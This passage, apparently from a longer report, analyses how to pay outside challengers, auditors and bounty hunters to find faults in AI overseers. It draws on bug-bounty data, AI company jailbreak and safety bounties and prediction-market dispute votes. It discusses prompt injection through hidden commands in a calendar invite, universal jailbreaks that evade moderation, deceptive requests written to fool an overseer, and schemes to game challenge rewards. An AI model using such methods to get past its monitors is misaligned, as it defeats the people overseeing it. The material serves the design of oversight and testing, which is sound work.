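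Buterin's market has the same danger. Someone could enter a model that approves a bad decision and have a friend flag it. The pair profits whenever the friend's reward exceeds what the model's owner loses, so the operator should set the owner's penalty above the reward. This is easier when seeding has brought the reward down to $158.

An outsider who submits requests to the AI may have no deposit at stake. They could write a deceptive request that fools the overseer, then claim a reward for reporting the result. This is fraud if the decision takes effect. The same attack is a useful test when the decision doesn't take effect, so the operator could provide a practice copy of the system and pay for successful attacks only there.

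Challengers may also hold back what they know. Suppose the overseer wrongly approves the same kind of payment twice a month. A challenger who explains the cause earns one $940 reward, and the operator can then fix the fault. By reporting only the individual payments, the challenger could earn about $11,300 in six months. The operator might notice the pattern sooner, and it can remove the temptation by paying much more for an explanation that leads to a repair.

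Rewards that grow over time encourage waiting too. If the reward will be 10% higher next month, a challenger gains by waiting unless there is at least a 9% chance that a rival will report the fault first. Rivals therefore make it riskier to delay reporting a fault, though they also make searching less profitable.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for the firms they audited

These calculations assume that people check more carefully when they earn more by doing so. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this over two years with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The state required each plant to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and reported to the regulator. Since the plants chose and paid the auditors, an auditor who reported violations could lose business.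 Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than the estimated cost of taking all the measurements, which suggests that auditors often didn't take them.

The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a different system. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditors a flat rate of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

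Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard, often by placing it just below the limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. The improvement was similar among auditors who worked under both systems at once, so it did not come simply from using more honest auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up.

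This is good evidence that checkers become more truthful when they no longer depend on the firm they check and someone verifies their work. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, though other evidence suggests the accuracy payments helped. Audits under the new system also cost almost twice the usual price, not counting the cost of repeating the measurements. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluators creates a conflict of interest much like the one in Gujarat.

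Unlike challengers in an open market, each auditor was assigned a plant and received a fee whether or not the plant broke the rules. False reports were also common enough for random rechecks to expose them. By contrast, rechecking 20% of the 9,415 approved decisions would take 1,883 checks and find only about two faults on average, so a lazy checker who called everything sound would look almost perfect. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract by the economist David Rahman in which the employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the checker reports it. They didn't need this because pollution already varied from day to day. An operator whose overseer rarely errs doesn't have that natural variation and would have to introduce faults itself.

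## What bug bounties and outside audits have delivered

Software companies were paying outsiders to find faults long before AI overseers existed. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of security flaws, and these programmes provide most of the evidence about how paid challengers behave. A security flaw is usually easier to confirm than a bad judgement, which gives bug bounties an advantage that AI oversight often lacks. Someone who reports that a file crashes a program can send the file to an engineer, who can open it to check.

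### What the browser makers got for their money

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of bounties for two web browsers.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Number of bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws that came through the bounty | 28% | 24% |

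The researchers concluded that the Chrome and Firefox bug bounty programmes were both cost-effective compared with employing full-time security researchers. Chrome usually paid little but offered a chance of a much larger reward, while Firefox paid a fixed amount. Chrome got far more reports for its money, but the browsers differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the payment scheme.

Bounties are cheap partly because the company pays nothing for a search that finds nothing. Most people who earned a reward from either browser earned only one, and the work rarely paid as well as a full-time job. We can't tell from the figures how many flaws everyone missed, because each company's figure is a share of patched flaws, which excludes any still undiscovered.

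A few people found most of the flaws rewarded by the bug bounty for curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier posts by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, describe it in unusual detail. In its first five and a half years, the bounty paid 27 people a total of $84,260 for 69 flaws. One of them, Harry Sintonen, found 25 of the flaws and earned $29,620, or roughly $5,400 a year. Only four others received more than two rewards.

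An open invitation may therefore attract thousands of people and still depend on a handful of them. If Sintonen had taken a demanding job in 2019, curl's bounty might have looked much less successful with the same rules and rewards.

### Why searchers move on

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for many organisations. Most programmes received a burst of valid reports within weeks of opening, followed by a long decline. On average, the discovery rate fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme would receive about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth.

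Rewards rose as flaws became harder to find, but not by enough to keep researchers searching in one programme. Maillart and colleagues multiplied the chance that a researcher makes a given number of finds by the total reward for that many. Each time the number of finds doubled, the result fell by about 27% within a single programme but rose by about 14% across all programmes together. A researcher who has already found the flaws that suit their skills therefore does better by moving to another programme.

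Bug hunters can switch to new programmes as they launch. In the simplest version of the analysis, each additional programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme. The researchers expected the oldest programmes to lose the most reports, but those programmes lost the fewest. When the analysis compared each programme only with itself over time, the estimated loss disappeared after about 16 months, perhaps because the people who readily switch had already left.

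Programmes with twice as many researchers also found about 2.1 times as many flaws. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for the theory that each person brings a different combination of skills and ways of thinking, so newcomers find flaws that others can't. The theory is plausible, but software with many flaws will also attract more researchers, and the study had no data on how much time anyone spent searching.

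They recommend focusing on recruiting newcomers rather than retaining people who have already done well. They also suggest publicizing major updates, raising rewards temporarily when there is new code to search, and lowering them when reviewers are overloaded. An operator of an AI overseer could do much the same by treating each new version as a new launch. Otherwise, a bounty that produced many reports in its first month may produce almost none a year later, and the operator could mistake the drop for evidence that few faults remain.

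### What AI companies pay for

OpenAI opened its Security Bug Bounty in April 2023 with rewards of $200 to $20,000, and in March 2025 it raised the maximum to $100,000 for exceptional findings. By then the programme had rewarded 209 reports, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later the total was 409, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so the programme rewarded almost as many reports in that year as in the previous two. Neither figure measures how serious the flaws were or includes the reports OpenAI rejected.

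OpenAI raised its rewards again in November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives an example from the announcement, in which a flaw that allows a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account would earn $51,577 instead of $6,500. The old rewards were modest for what was at stake. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports that the firm Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

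OpenAI's new maximum reward of $171,925 is an illustration, and the company has not paid that amount to anyone. The calculation starts from the unchanged $100,000 for an exceptional flaw and applies three multipliers: 1.30 for a recently launched feature, 1.15 for a high-quality report, and a top loyalty bonus, which must also be 1.15 to reach the published total.

Two of these bonuses fit the evidence from HackerOne fairly well. Paying more for bugs in new features directs people to code that nobody has searched, and paying for a reliable demonstration makes the reviewers' work easier. The loyalty bonus is harder to justify if Maillart and colleagues are right that newcomers find what regulars miss. It might still help by keeping someone like Sintonen, or by rewarding people whose reports the reviewers have learned to trust.

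All of this concerns ordinary security, such as who can read whose data. OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for harm caused by the behaviour of its AI systems. It covers agents that take harmful actions, leaks of confidential information about how the models reason, and ways around the company's account controls. An outsider can earn a reward by showing that an attacker's text can take control of a user's agent, as the hidden commands in Miyamura's calendar invite did. The attack has to work at least half the time. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which summarises a press report, puts the top reward at $7,500.

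General jailbreaks don't qualify. OpenAI gives the example of a prompt that makes the model use rude language or repeat something anyone could find with a search engine. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and that it can fix with a specific step.

Google's AI bug bounty, announced in October 2025, has a different scope. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, it pays for reports of flaws that enable rogue actions, theft of sensitive data, phishing or model theft. It excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. Google says it cares about these but doesn't think a bounty is the right way to handle problems with content, and asks people to report them through the feedback button in its products. Its earlier programme had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products.

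OpenAI pays for biology jailbreaks only through a private programme. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. It offered $10,000 to the first team to succeed with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the set to five questions and again offered $25,000. In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the prize to $50,000. Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI didn't mention in the July announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes.

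| Programme | Who can take part | What earns a reward | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Public | Security flaws in products and infrastructure | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Public | Reproducible harm by agents, leaks, evasion of account controls | $7,500, according to press reports |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | One prompt that defeats the whole biosafety test | $50,000 |
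| Google's AI programme | Public | Rogue actions, data theft, help with phishing, model theft | $30,000 |

### Would an overseer's mistake earn a reward?

None of these programmes lists misjudgement by an AI overseer as a category, but some would pay for it indirectly. If an attacker's text gets an agent to delete someone's files and the overseer approves the command, the finder could claim a bounty under OpenAI's rules for agents. The bounty would be for the harm, and OpenAI would pay it even if there had been no overseer.

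The biology bounty comes closest to testing an overseer directly. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 versions, entrants had to get the model to answer a set of questions in a new chat without triggering moderation, the automated check on users' requests and the model's replies. A winning prompt would therefore prove that the check had missed a series of faults. OpenAI could settle a claim by running the prompt with questions it had already chosen, which is far easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar action was harmful.

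Most faults in the case of 10,000 decisions a month would earn no bounty. Suppose the overseer approves a payment to the wrong supplier because it misread an invoice. No attacker was involved, and the finder could not show that the mistake happens half the time, because the same overseer might judge a similar invoice correctly tomorrow. The finder would earn nothing even if the mistake cost the customer $5,000. False alarms, in which the overseer blocks sound work, don't qualify either, though the customer may lose a lot from them.

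The 50% requirement also excludes some real attacks. An attacker who can make ten attempts with a method that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has a good reason for the requirement, since without it staff could waste days trying to reproduce a failure that may have been chance. An operator worried about persistent attackers could accept lower success rates if the reporter supplies a program that runs the attack many times and counts the successes.

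These bounties also differ from open challenge in that they ask people to produce a failure themselves, usually by attacking a product through their own account, rather than look through decisions the overseer has already made. That works well for finding reusable attacks but will rarely uncover an unprovoked mistake in somebody else's case. Punto Informatico mentions in passing that someone recently found flaws in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own models. An outside bounty hunter would have trouble looking for such flaws because the system runs inside the company.

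### How AI-written reports ended a successful bounty

Curl's bug bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws before it closed on 31 January 2026. About a year before the closure, Stenberg had called it "an absolute and undisputed success". In the first five and a half years, 15% of the 477 reports described a real security flaw and another 19% described an ordinary bug. During 2025, the share describing a real security flaw fell below 5% as people began submitting unchecked reports written by AI models.

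AI made poor bug reports easy to produce. Curl paid about $500 even for a minor flaw. If a report costs its sender $5 in time and fees and requires no deposit, filing it is profitable on average whenever the chance of earning that reward is above 1%.

The work of reviewing reports did not shrink in the same way. Curl's security team has seven members, and each report occupied three or four of them for at least half an hour and sometimes three hours. That comes to at least 10 person-hours per real flaw when 15% of reports are confirmed, and at least 30 when 5% are. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl. The team also received at least 19 unsuccessful reports for each real flaw, twice as many as the human reviewers in the 10,000-decision case could handle.

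Stenberg had noticed earlier that obvious rubbish does little damage because the team can dismiss it in minutes. A long, well-written report of a flaw that doesn't exist takes much longer to dismiss. AI models are very good at producing such reports, and some people who submitted them seemed to believe they were helping.

The project tried several remedies before giving up. LWN recounts that Stenberg added a question asking whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped somewhat. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who file bad reports, but this matters little to someone whose account is a week old.

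People repeatedly suggested that curl charge a deposit and return it if the report proved correct. Stenberg preferred to drop the reward. Taking payments from many countries means handling refunds, disputed charges and complaints, and a fee would also deter some people who had found a real flaw. These objections matter most for a small volunteer project. A company that already bills its customers could collect deposits more easily, though it would still lose honest reporters who can't or won't pay.

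Curl's experience was also unusual at the time. HackerOne found that the number of reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg couldn't explain the difference. A bounty can evidently run for a long time without attracting a flood of reports, but its operator may not be able to predict when one will start.

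### From bad reports to too many good ones

Reports kept coming after curl stopped paying for them, and their quality improved. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reports that curl returned to HackerOne in March and that worthless AI submissions were no longer a problem. The project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. The share that described a real security flaw had recovered to 15–16%, although almost every reporter now used AI.

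Dropping the reward may partly explain the better reports, by driving away time-wasters, but AI tools were also improving over the same months. In an informal poll, Stenberg asked other projects whether they had seen the same trend, and people from more than 20 of them, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they had. Curl's decision can't explain the improvement at those projects.

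Programmes that pay still receive worthless reports. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) reports that Google plans an update in the first quarter of 2027. The programme had paid $100 to $31,337 per flaw since 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Intel has also suspended a bounty of up to $100,000 per flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*, but has not confirmed that AI-written reports were the reason.

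Google's description and curl's may be more alike than they sound. At curl, about five in six reports still don't describe a security flaw, but many of those describe something else worth fixing. Earlier in the year, about 43% of reports described ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026), so well over half of all reports were useful in some way, compared with 35% in the bounty's first five and a half years. A programme that pays only for security flaws would count most of those useful reports as failures. An AI operator could likewise receive a challenge that is wrong about the decision but right that the overseer's instructions are unclear.

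Good reports also take time to handle. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg's account of working longer hours than ever while "the flood keeps coming". In April Stenberg had predicted that curl might publish close to 50 security flaws in 2026, compared with about 12 a year earlier in the decade. One report a day would produce roughly that many if 15% identified real flaws. In June, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the number of flaws waiting for the next release rose from 13 to 18 in a week.

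AI-assisted reporters also tend to find the same things. Stenberg sees detailed duplicate reports so similar that he doesn't think people could have written them independently. Maillart and colleagues' argument for a large crowd depends on each person searching differently. If a thousand challengers use the same two or three models, the crowd may be much less varied despite its size, and the operator has to read every duplicate to discover this.

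Projects cope better when software can check submissions first. Curl had no comparable trouble with bad code contributions, because about 200 automated jobs test each one before a person looks at it. Google has suggested that bounty hunters turn to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements instead of reports of flaws. For an AI overseer, the nearest equivalent would be to accept a challenge only if it includes an input that reproduces the failure when the operator runs it. This rule would exclude many disputes about judgement, because they have no such test.

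### What AI tools found when someone checked their work

AI tools have improved curl as well as flooding it with reports. Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* reports that tools including Zeropath, AISLE and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, including fixes for at least a dozen confirmed security flaws. In its marketing material, AISLE claims credit for five of those flaws and 24 code changes. Stenberg has also praised the new kind of tool.

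Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl's code after these tools had already searched it. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, May 2026) describes a scan of 178,000 lines that reported five flaws. According to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, the security team took a few hours to establish that one was a real flaw of low severity and another was an ordinary bug. The other three reports described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation.

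A month later, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code in cooperation with OpenAI. Stenberg presumed that the engineer used OpenAI's models. He also described a batch of 45 findings from an AI tool. The suggested fix for one of them would have introduced the flaw that the tool reported.

| Source of the findings | Findings | Confirmed security flaws | Ordinary bugs |
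|---|---|---|---|
| All bounty reports in the first five and a half years | 477 | 73 | 92 |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits engineer, June 2026 | 22 | 1 within the first week | Not yet sorted |
| AI tool's batch of 45 | 45 | 5 | 36 |

The batch of 45 shows why a single success rate can mislead. Only 11% of the findings were security flaws, a lower share than the average for reports that year, but 91% pointed to something wrong with the code. Stenberg considers the findings high-quality but thinks the tool labels bugs as security flaws far too often. The rows also can't be used to rank the methods, since each search started from code that the earlier ones had already improved.

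Companies that search their own products with AI report much larger numbers. Microsoft's monthly updates fixed 79 flaws in March 2026, 167 in April and 966 in September, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Microsoft began using Mythos around April. The increase suggests that earlier bounties may have missed many flaws, though some of the increase may be minor flaws that nobody would have bothered to report before.

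Repairs for known flaws can also fail. TechRadar describes a test by the security company 1Password in which AI wrote patches for known flaws. About 49% of the patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw, another 20% fixed the flaw but changed how the software behaved, and 26% were clean. Results improved when the AI had more background information. An operator that rewards challengers for explaining how to repair an overseer should therefore test each repair before paying for it.

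### Open bounties and appointed reviewers

Several of the searches above were not open to everyone. Trail of Bits was chosen to examine curl, and OpenAI has chosen the security company Cathedral Systems to test its defences alongside OpenAI staff. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reports that the partnership accompanies the higher bounties, so OpenAI treats the two as complements.

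An appointed reviewer produces far fewer reports to sort through than a bounty program, and the company knows who is responsible for them. The reviewer also gets paid whether or not there is anything to find, so the company can have a system examined even when nobody expects many faults, as with the well-searched software that bounty hunters avoid. It can also tell the reviewer to spend a week on the dullest part of the system, which bounty hunters would be unlikely to choose.

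The other main advantage of an audit is access to private records. Curl's code is public, so the Trail of Bits engineer could see little that an unpaid stranger couldn't, but an AI overseer's records are usually private. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's approval model, it used records of real coding sessions, which Anthropic could hardly have published because such records contain customers' code and sometimes their passwords. A bounty hunter outside the company can try to fool the overseer but can't see the mistakes it made when nobody was trying to fool it.

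Outsiders are also limited by what they have permission to test. Under OpenAI's safety bounty, anyone who tests an agent connected to another company's service must also obey that company's terms. A tester with OpenAI's permission to attack an agent could still break the rules of the email provider whose messages the agent reads. Agents often use several services, so the most realistic tests may need consent from companies that have no stake in the result. Appointed reviewers need the same permissions, but the company that hires them can help get them or build copies of the services for them to attack.

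The weakness of appointing auditors is that the company picks its own critic. In Gujarat, auditors reported much more truthfully after the plants they inspected stopped choosing and paying them, although other changes were made at the same time. Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, welcomed the partnership by saying that OpenAI was "setting an important example". Praising a client is not wrong, but a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to moderate its findings.

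Cathedral's researchers will also use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. These models are capable, but they may share blind spots with the systems they check. An independent reviewer should repeat at least part of the search, using a different developer's model and some work by hand.

Bounties do not remove the conflict of interest either, because the company still writes the rules, judges the reports and decides how much to pay. Curl had a more independent arrangement, in which an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards and gave the project 20% of the money it spent on each bounty. A company paying from its own budget saves money by rejecting a report, whereas curl gained a little whenever it confirmed a flaw, and its team still rejected most reports.

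Anthropic has promised to embed outside evaluators, which would give a few people much more access than any of these bounties. They could examine failed tests and incidents that never affected a customer. Whether that access makes them effective depends on who pays them, who can dismiss them and whether they can report their findings without the company's approval. An evaluator who has full access but can't publish can still warn the developer, but gives everyone else little reason to trust the overseer.

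### What outsiders may publish

For the last year of its bounty, curl published every security report after dealing with it, including the worthless ones, so anyone could see how the team had reached its decision. Stenberg recommends this openness because it builds trust and lets other people suggest improvements. The team also writes its own public notice for each flaw, which prevents reporters from exaggerating what they found.

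OpenAI publishes a list of confirmed flaws to which it has assigned identification numbers, and credits the reporter on request. Customers can learn from this list which flaws OpenAI has accepted, but they cannot use it to check whether the company was right to reject other reports.

Secrecy is easier to justify in the biology programme, because a prompt that defeats the safeguards would be useful to someone planning an attack. A non-disclosure agreement can keep the prompt secret while the company fixes the flaw. But if it also stops entrants from revealing that they succeeded, the public will hear only the company's account of how well its safeguards worked.

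An operator can avoid much of this conflict by publishing numbers without methods. Curl's figures for reports received, confirmed and rejected let outsiders see that its bounty worked for five years and then failed. The operator of a biology bounty could publish how many people took part, how many hours they spent and how many of the questions the best entry answered, none of which would help anyone build a weapon.

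## Who decides whether a reported fault is real

A bounty goes to whoever convinces the adjudicator, whether or not the fault is real. The adjudicator's rulings also determine who forfeits a deposit, which models gain weight in Buterin's market, and which failures a developer adds to its tests. An operator can check reports of faults it planted against its own list, and a computer can rerun a disputed calculation, but someone has to judge every other report.

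| Adjudicator | Main advantage | Who could profit from a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human jury | Can weigh context and consent | Challengers who invent faults |
| The overseer's developer | Has the records and can rerun the case | The developer |
| Token holders who vote | No single company controls the verdict | Voters with money at stake |
| Another AI model | Fast and cheap | Anyone who knows how to fool it |

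### How many reports a jury can handle

Buterin favours a human jury helped by language models, according to AMBCrypto's *Why 'info finance' is the future, not 'AI governance,' per Vitalik Buterin*. With the earlier reward of $1,000, deposit of $200 and filing cost of $40, a report is worth filing if it has more than a 20% chance of success, so up to five reports can arrive for each real fault. Reviewers who can check 100 cases a month could therefore handle the reports on 20 real faults, which is more than the 10 that a single overseer misses.

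Seeding adds to the reviewers' workload. If challengers find 25 seeded faults and five real ones, up to 150 reports could arrive. The operator can settle 25 of them from its list of seeded faults, but the remaining 125 are more than the reviewers can check.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a jury wrongly upholds a share f of invented reports, each one earns its author an average of

1,000f − 200(1 − f) − 40 = 1,200f − 240

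dollars. This is positive when f is above 0.2, so inventing faults becomes profitable once the jury upholds more than one false report in five. At one in four, an invented report earns $60 on average, and someone with a language model could file thousands. If the model cuts the filing cost to $5, inventing faults pays once the jury upholds about 17% of them. Inventors will also concentrate on whatever kind of case confuses jurors most, so a low average error rate is not enough protection.

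Assigning more jurors to each case reduces errors but also reduces the number of cases that can be judged. The table assumes that people can give 100 individual verdicts a month, that each juror is right 80% of the time, that jurors err independently and that the majority decides. If a jury sometimes upholds mistaken reports, fault-finders also have more reason to report weaker suspicions, which adds to the jury's workload.

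| Jurors per case | Wrong verdicts | Cases a month | Chance of a real fault above which reporting pays | Most reports per real fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100 | 0% | No limit |
| 3 | 10% | 33 | 12% | 8 |
| 5 | 6% | 20 | 16% | 6 |

In the worst case, three-person juries would have time to review only four real faults a month, along with the false reports that come in, and five-person juries would have time for only three. Many challengers will be surer of their reports than the worst case assumes, and the operator can also raise the deposit. With three jurors, a deposit of $450 cuts the maximum from about eight reports per real fault to between three and four.

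Extra jurors help much less if they share a misunderstanding. Jurors may also be less reliable than the table assumes. The deep funding jurors' disagreements over Ethereum's core projects implied that each juror was right about three-quarters of the time. If a single juror were no more accurate than that at judging faults, reporting invented faults would be profitable.

### When 100 answers stand for a million

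Suppose that, in distilled human judgement, one model's list of answers matches the jury on 90 of 100 randomly chosen yes-or-no questions. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so the list would probably match the jury on between 84% and 96% of all the questions. The uncertainty is almost the same whether the full list has 10,000 questions or a million. Halving it would take 400 jury answers instead of 100.

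A test of 100 questions is precise enough to reject a bad list but not to rank good ones reliably. If one list would match the jury 90% of the time and another 87%, and their errors are independent, the worse list has more than a one in five chance of scoring higher.

Rare faults are even harder to detect. If the jury examines 100 random answers and finds nothing wrong, up to 3% of all answers could still be faulty at the usual 95% confidence level, or 30,000 in a million. A larger sample would narrow the range, but it would not correct the jurors' biases.

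### When the developer rules on its own faults

A developer is often the best-informed judge of a reported fault. It has the overseer's records, can rerun the case and doesn't have to show private data to strangers. But it saves the bounty if it rejects the report, and may also avoid losing customers.

Bookmakers have a similar conflict of interest. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, mentions allegations that even legitimate American operators have used a legal loophole to refuse payouts. It argues that the operator of a prediction market has no such motive, because traders' stakes cover the winnings and the total payout is the same whichever side wins.

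An AI developer could borrow this arrangement by giving a year's bounty money to an outside body and agreeing not to take back what is left. Rejecting reports would then save the developer no money on bounties, but it would still have a reason to reject a report that could lose it a large contract.

An independent reviewer could guard against wrongful rejections by re-examining a random 10% of rejected reports. If the developer wrongly rejected 20 reports in a year, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The penalty would also have to be large. A developer that saves $50,000 by rejecting a valid report, with a 10% chance of being caught, comes out ahead on average if the penalty is less than $500,000.

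Letting somebody else decide has a drawback too, because it can leave nobody responsible. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports that most prediction-market companies settle disputes themselves. Polymarket, where people bet on real-world events, leaves them to an outside service called UMA, whose voters are mostly anonymous. The investor Nic Carter told the newspaper that Polymarket should take responsibility itself.

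### What happened when token holders voted

Under UMA's open-challenge procedure, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and the outcome stands unless somebody disputes it within a fixed period. A dispute can lead to a vote among people who hold UMA's tokens, weighted by how many they hold. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the ballots stay hidden until voting closes, a vote takes two to four days, and voters who choose the wrong answer (in practice, the one that loses the vote) lose tokens.

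In March 2025, Polymarket users had about $7 million at stake on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reports that the market's probability of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and the bet resolved as "yes" although there was no official agreement. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* says that a large token holder swayed the vote on the outcome. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its users' expectations but refused refunds. It promised better monitoring, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

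The next big dispute was over what counts as a suit. Traders had bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear one in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025, and he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts the trading volume at more than $200 million. The first ruling was "yes", but after a dispute the token holders decided on "no". Traders alleged manipulation both times, which UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied. The final ruling did at least match UMA's decision in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, as The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* recounts.

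UMA responded by letting Polymarket restrict who could propose outcomes. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that 177 addresses were approved by November 2025, and that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. But the governance proposal behind the change, Poettcker's *UMIP-189* (2025), left the same token holders to decide disputes.

The number of cases later rose again. *Deväť krypto veľrýb ovláda sporné stávky na Polymarkete za miliardy dolárov*, a summary by the broker XTB, reports that 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume went through the dispute process in April 2026, compared with 79 six months earlier. Trading on Polymarket had also grown quickly, so the increase doesn't show that the proposals had become worse.

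A Wall Street Journal analysis, reproduced by Mint, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes over the past year, or nearly one in five. The ten largest wallets usually held more than half the votes. XTB adds that the nine most influential wallets almost always voted the same way and won.

These figures show that some voters had a motive to cheat and that a few had the power to decide disputes. They don't prove that anyone voted dishonestly, and large holders may often agree because the answer is obvious. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost money.

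The penalty for voting with the minority can also lead people to vote against their own judgment. A voter who is fairly sure the right answer is "no", but expects the largest holders to vote "yes", saves money by voting "yes". *SoK* compares this to a beauty contest in which judges try to pick the contestant the other judges will pick. This voting system works when the truth is the obvious answer for everyone to choose, but a true report of a subtle fault may not be obvious.

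The penalty also won't deter a voter with enough at stake. If voting with the minority costs $500 and winning the bet is worth $50,000, a voter gains by backing their own side whenever their vote has more than a 1% chance of changing the result. In AI oversight, a developer could buy tokens and vote on its own faults. An operator who knows the jurors' identities can exclude anyone with an interest in the case, but this is much harder when voters are anonymous.

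### Asking another AI model

An AI adjudicator could rule on every report within minutes. Wen and colleagues tested five models with web search on 259 settled Polymarket disputes, telling them to use only information from before each decision. The best model agreed with UMA's ruling 89.6% of the time and the worst 71.4%.

The study measured how often the models agreed with UMA's rulings, not whether those rulings were correct. A model that ruled "yes" on the mineral deal would therefore have scored a point. Several models also gave the same answer on nearly every repeated run, but that consistency doesn't show that their answers were right. The results are more encouraging for routine disputes than for those in which UMA may have erred.

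The danger is greatest when the adjudicator shares the overseer's error. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If they err independently, the adjudicator rejects only 10% of correct reports about faults the overseer missed. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, the average in Kohli's panel, it rejects

0.1 + 0.391 × 0.9 = 45%

of them. If the adjudicator is a copy of the overseer and always repeats its judgement, it rejects them all. A challenger's evidence might change the adjudicator's mind, which this calculation ignores. If it doesn't, challengers will stop reporting that kind of fault.

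AI judges tend to favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and a clever report can mislead them. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* suggests using AI as a stage between automatic acceptance and human judgement, with people deciding ambiguous cases. This saves human time only if the AI can tell which cases are ambiguous. The operator should also have people check some of the AI's confident rejections, since a case may not look ambiguous to the judge if it shares a blind spot with the model being judged.

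### Scoring reports against one another

Peer prediction pays for honest reports without anyone knowing the truth. It scores a report by how much it helps predict someone else's report on the same case. For two reporters, A and B, the rule in Qiu, Carroll and Allen's *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) is

A's score = ln P(B's report, given A's report) − ln P(B's report)

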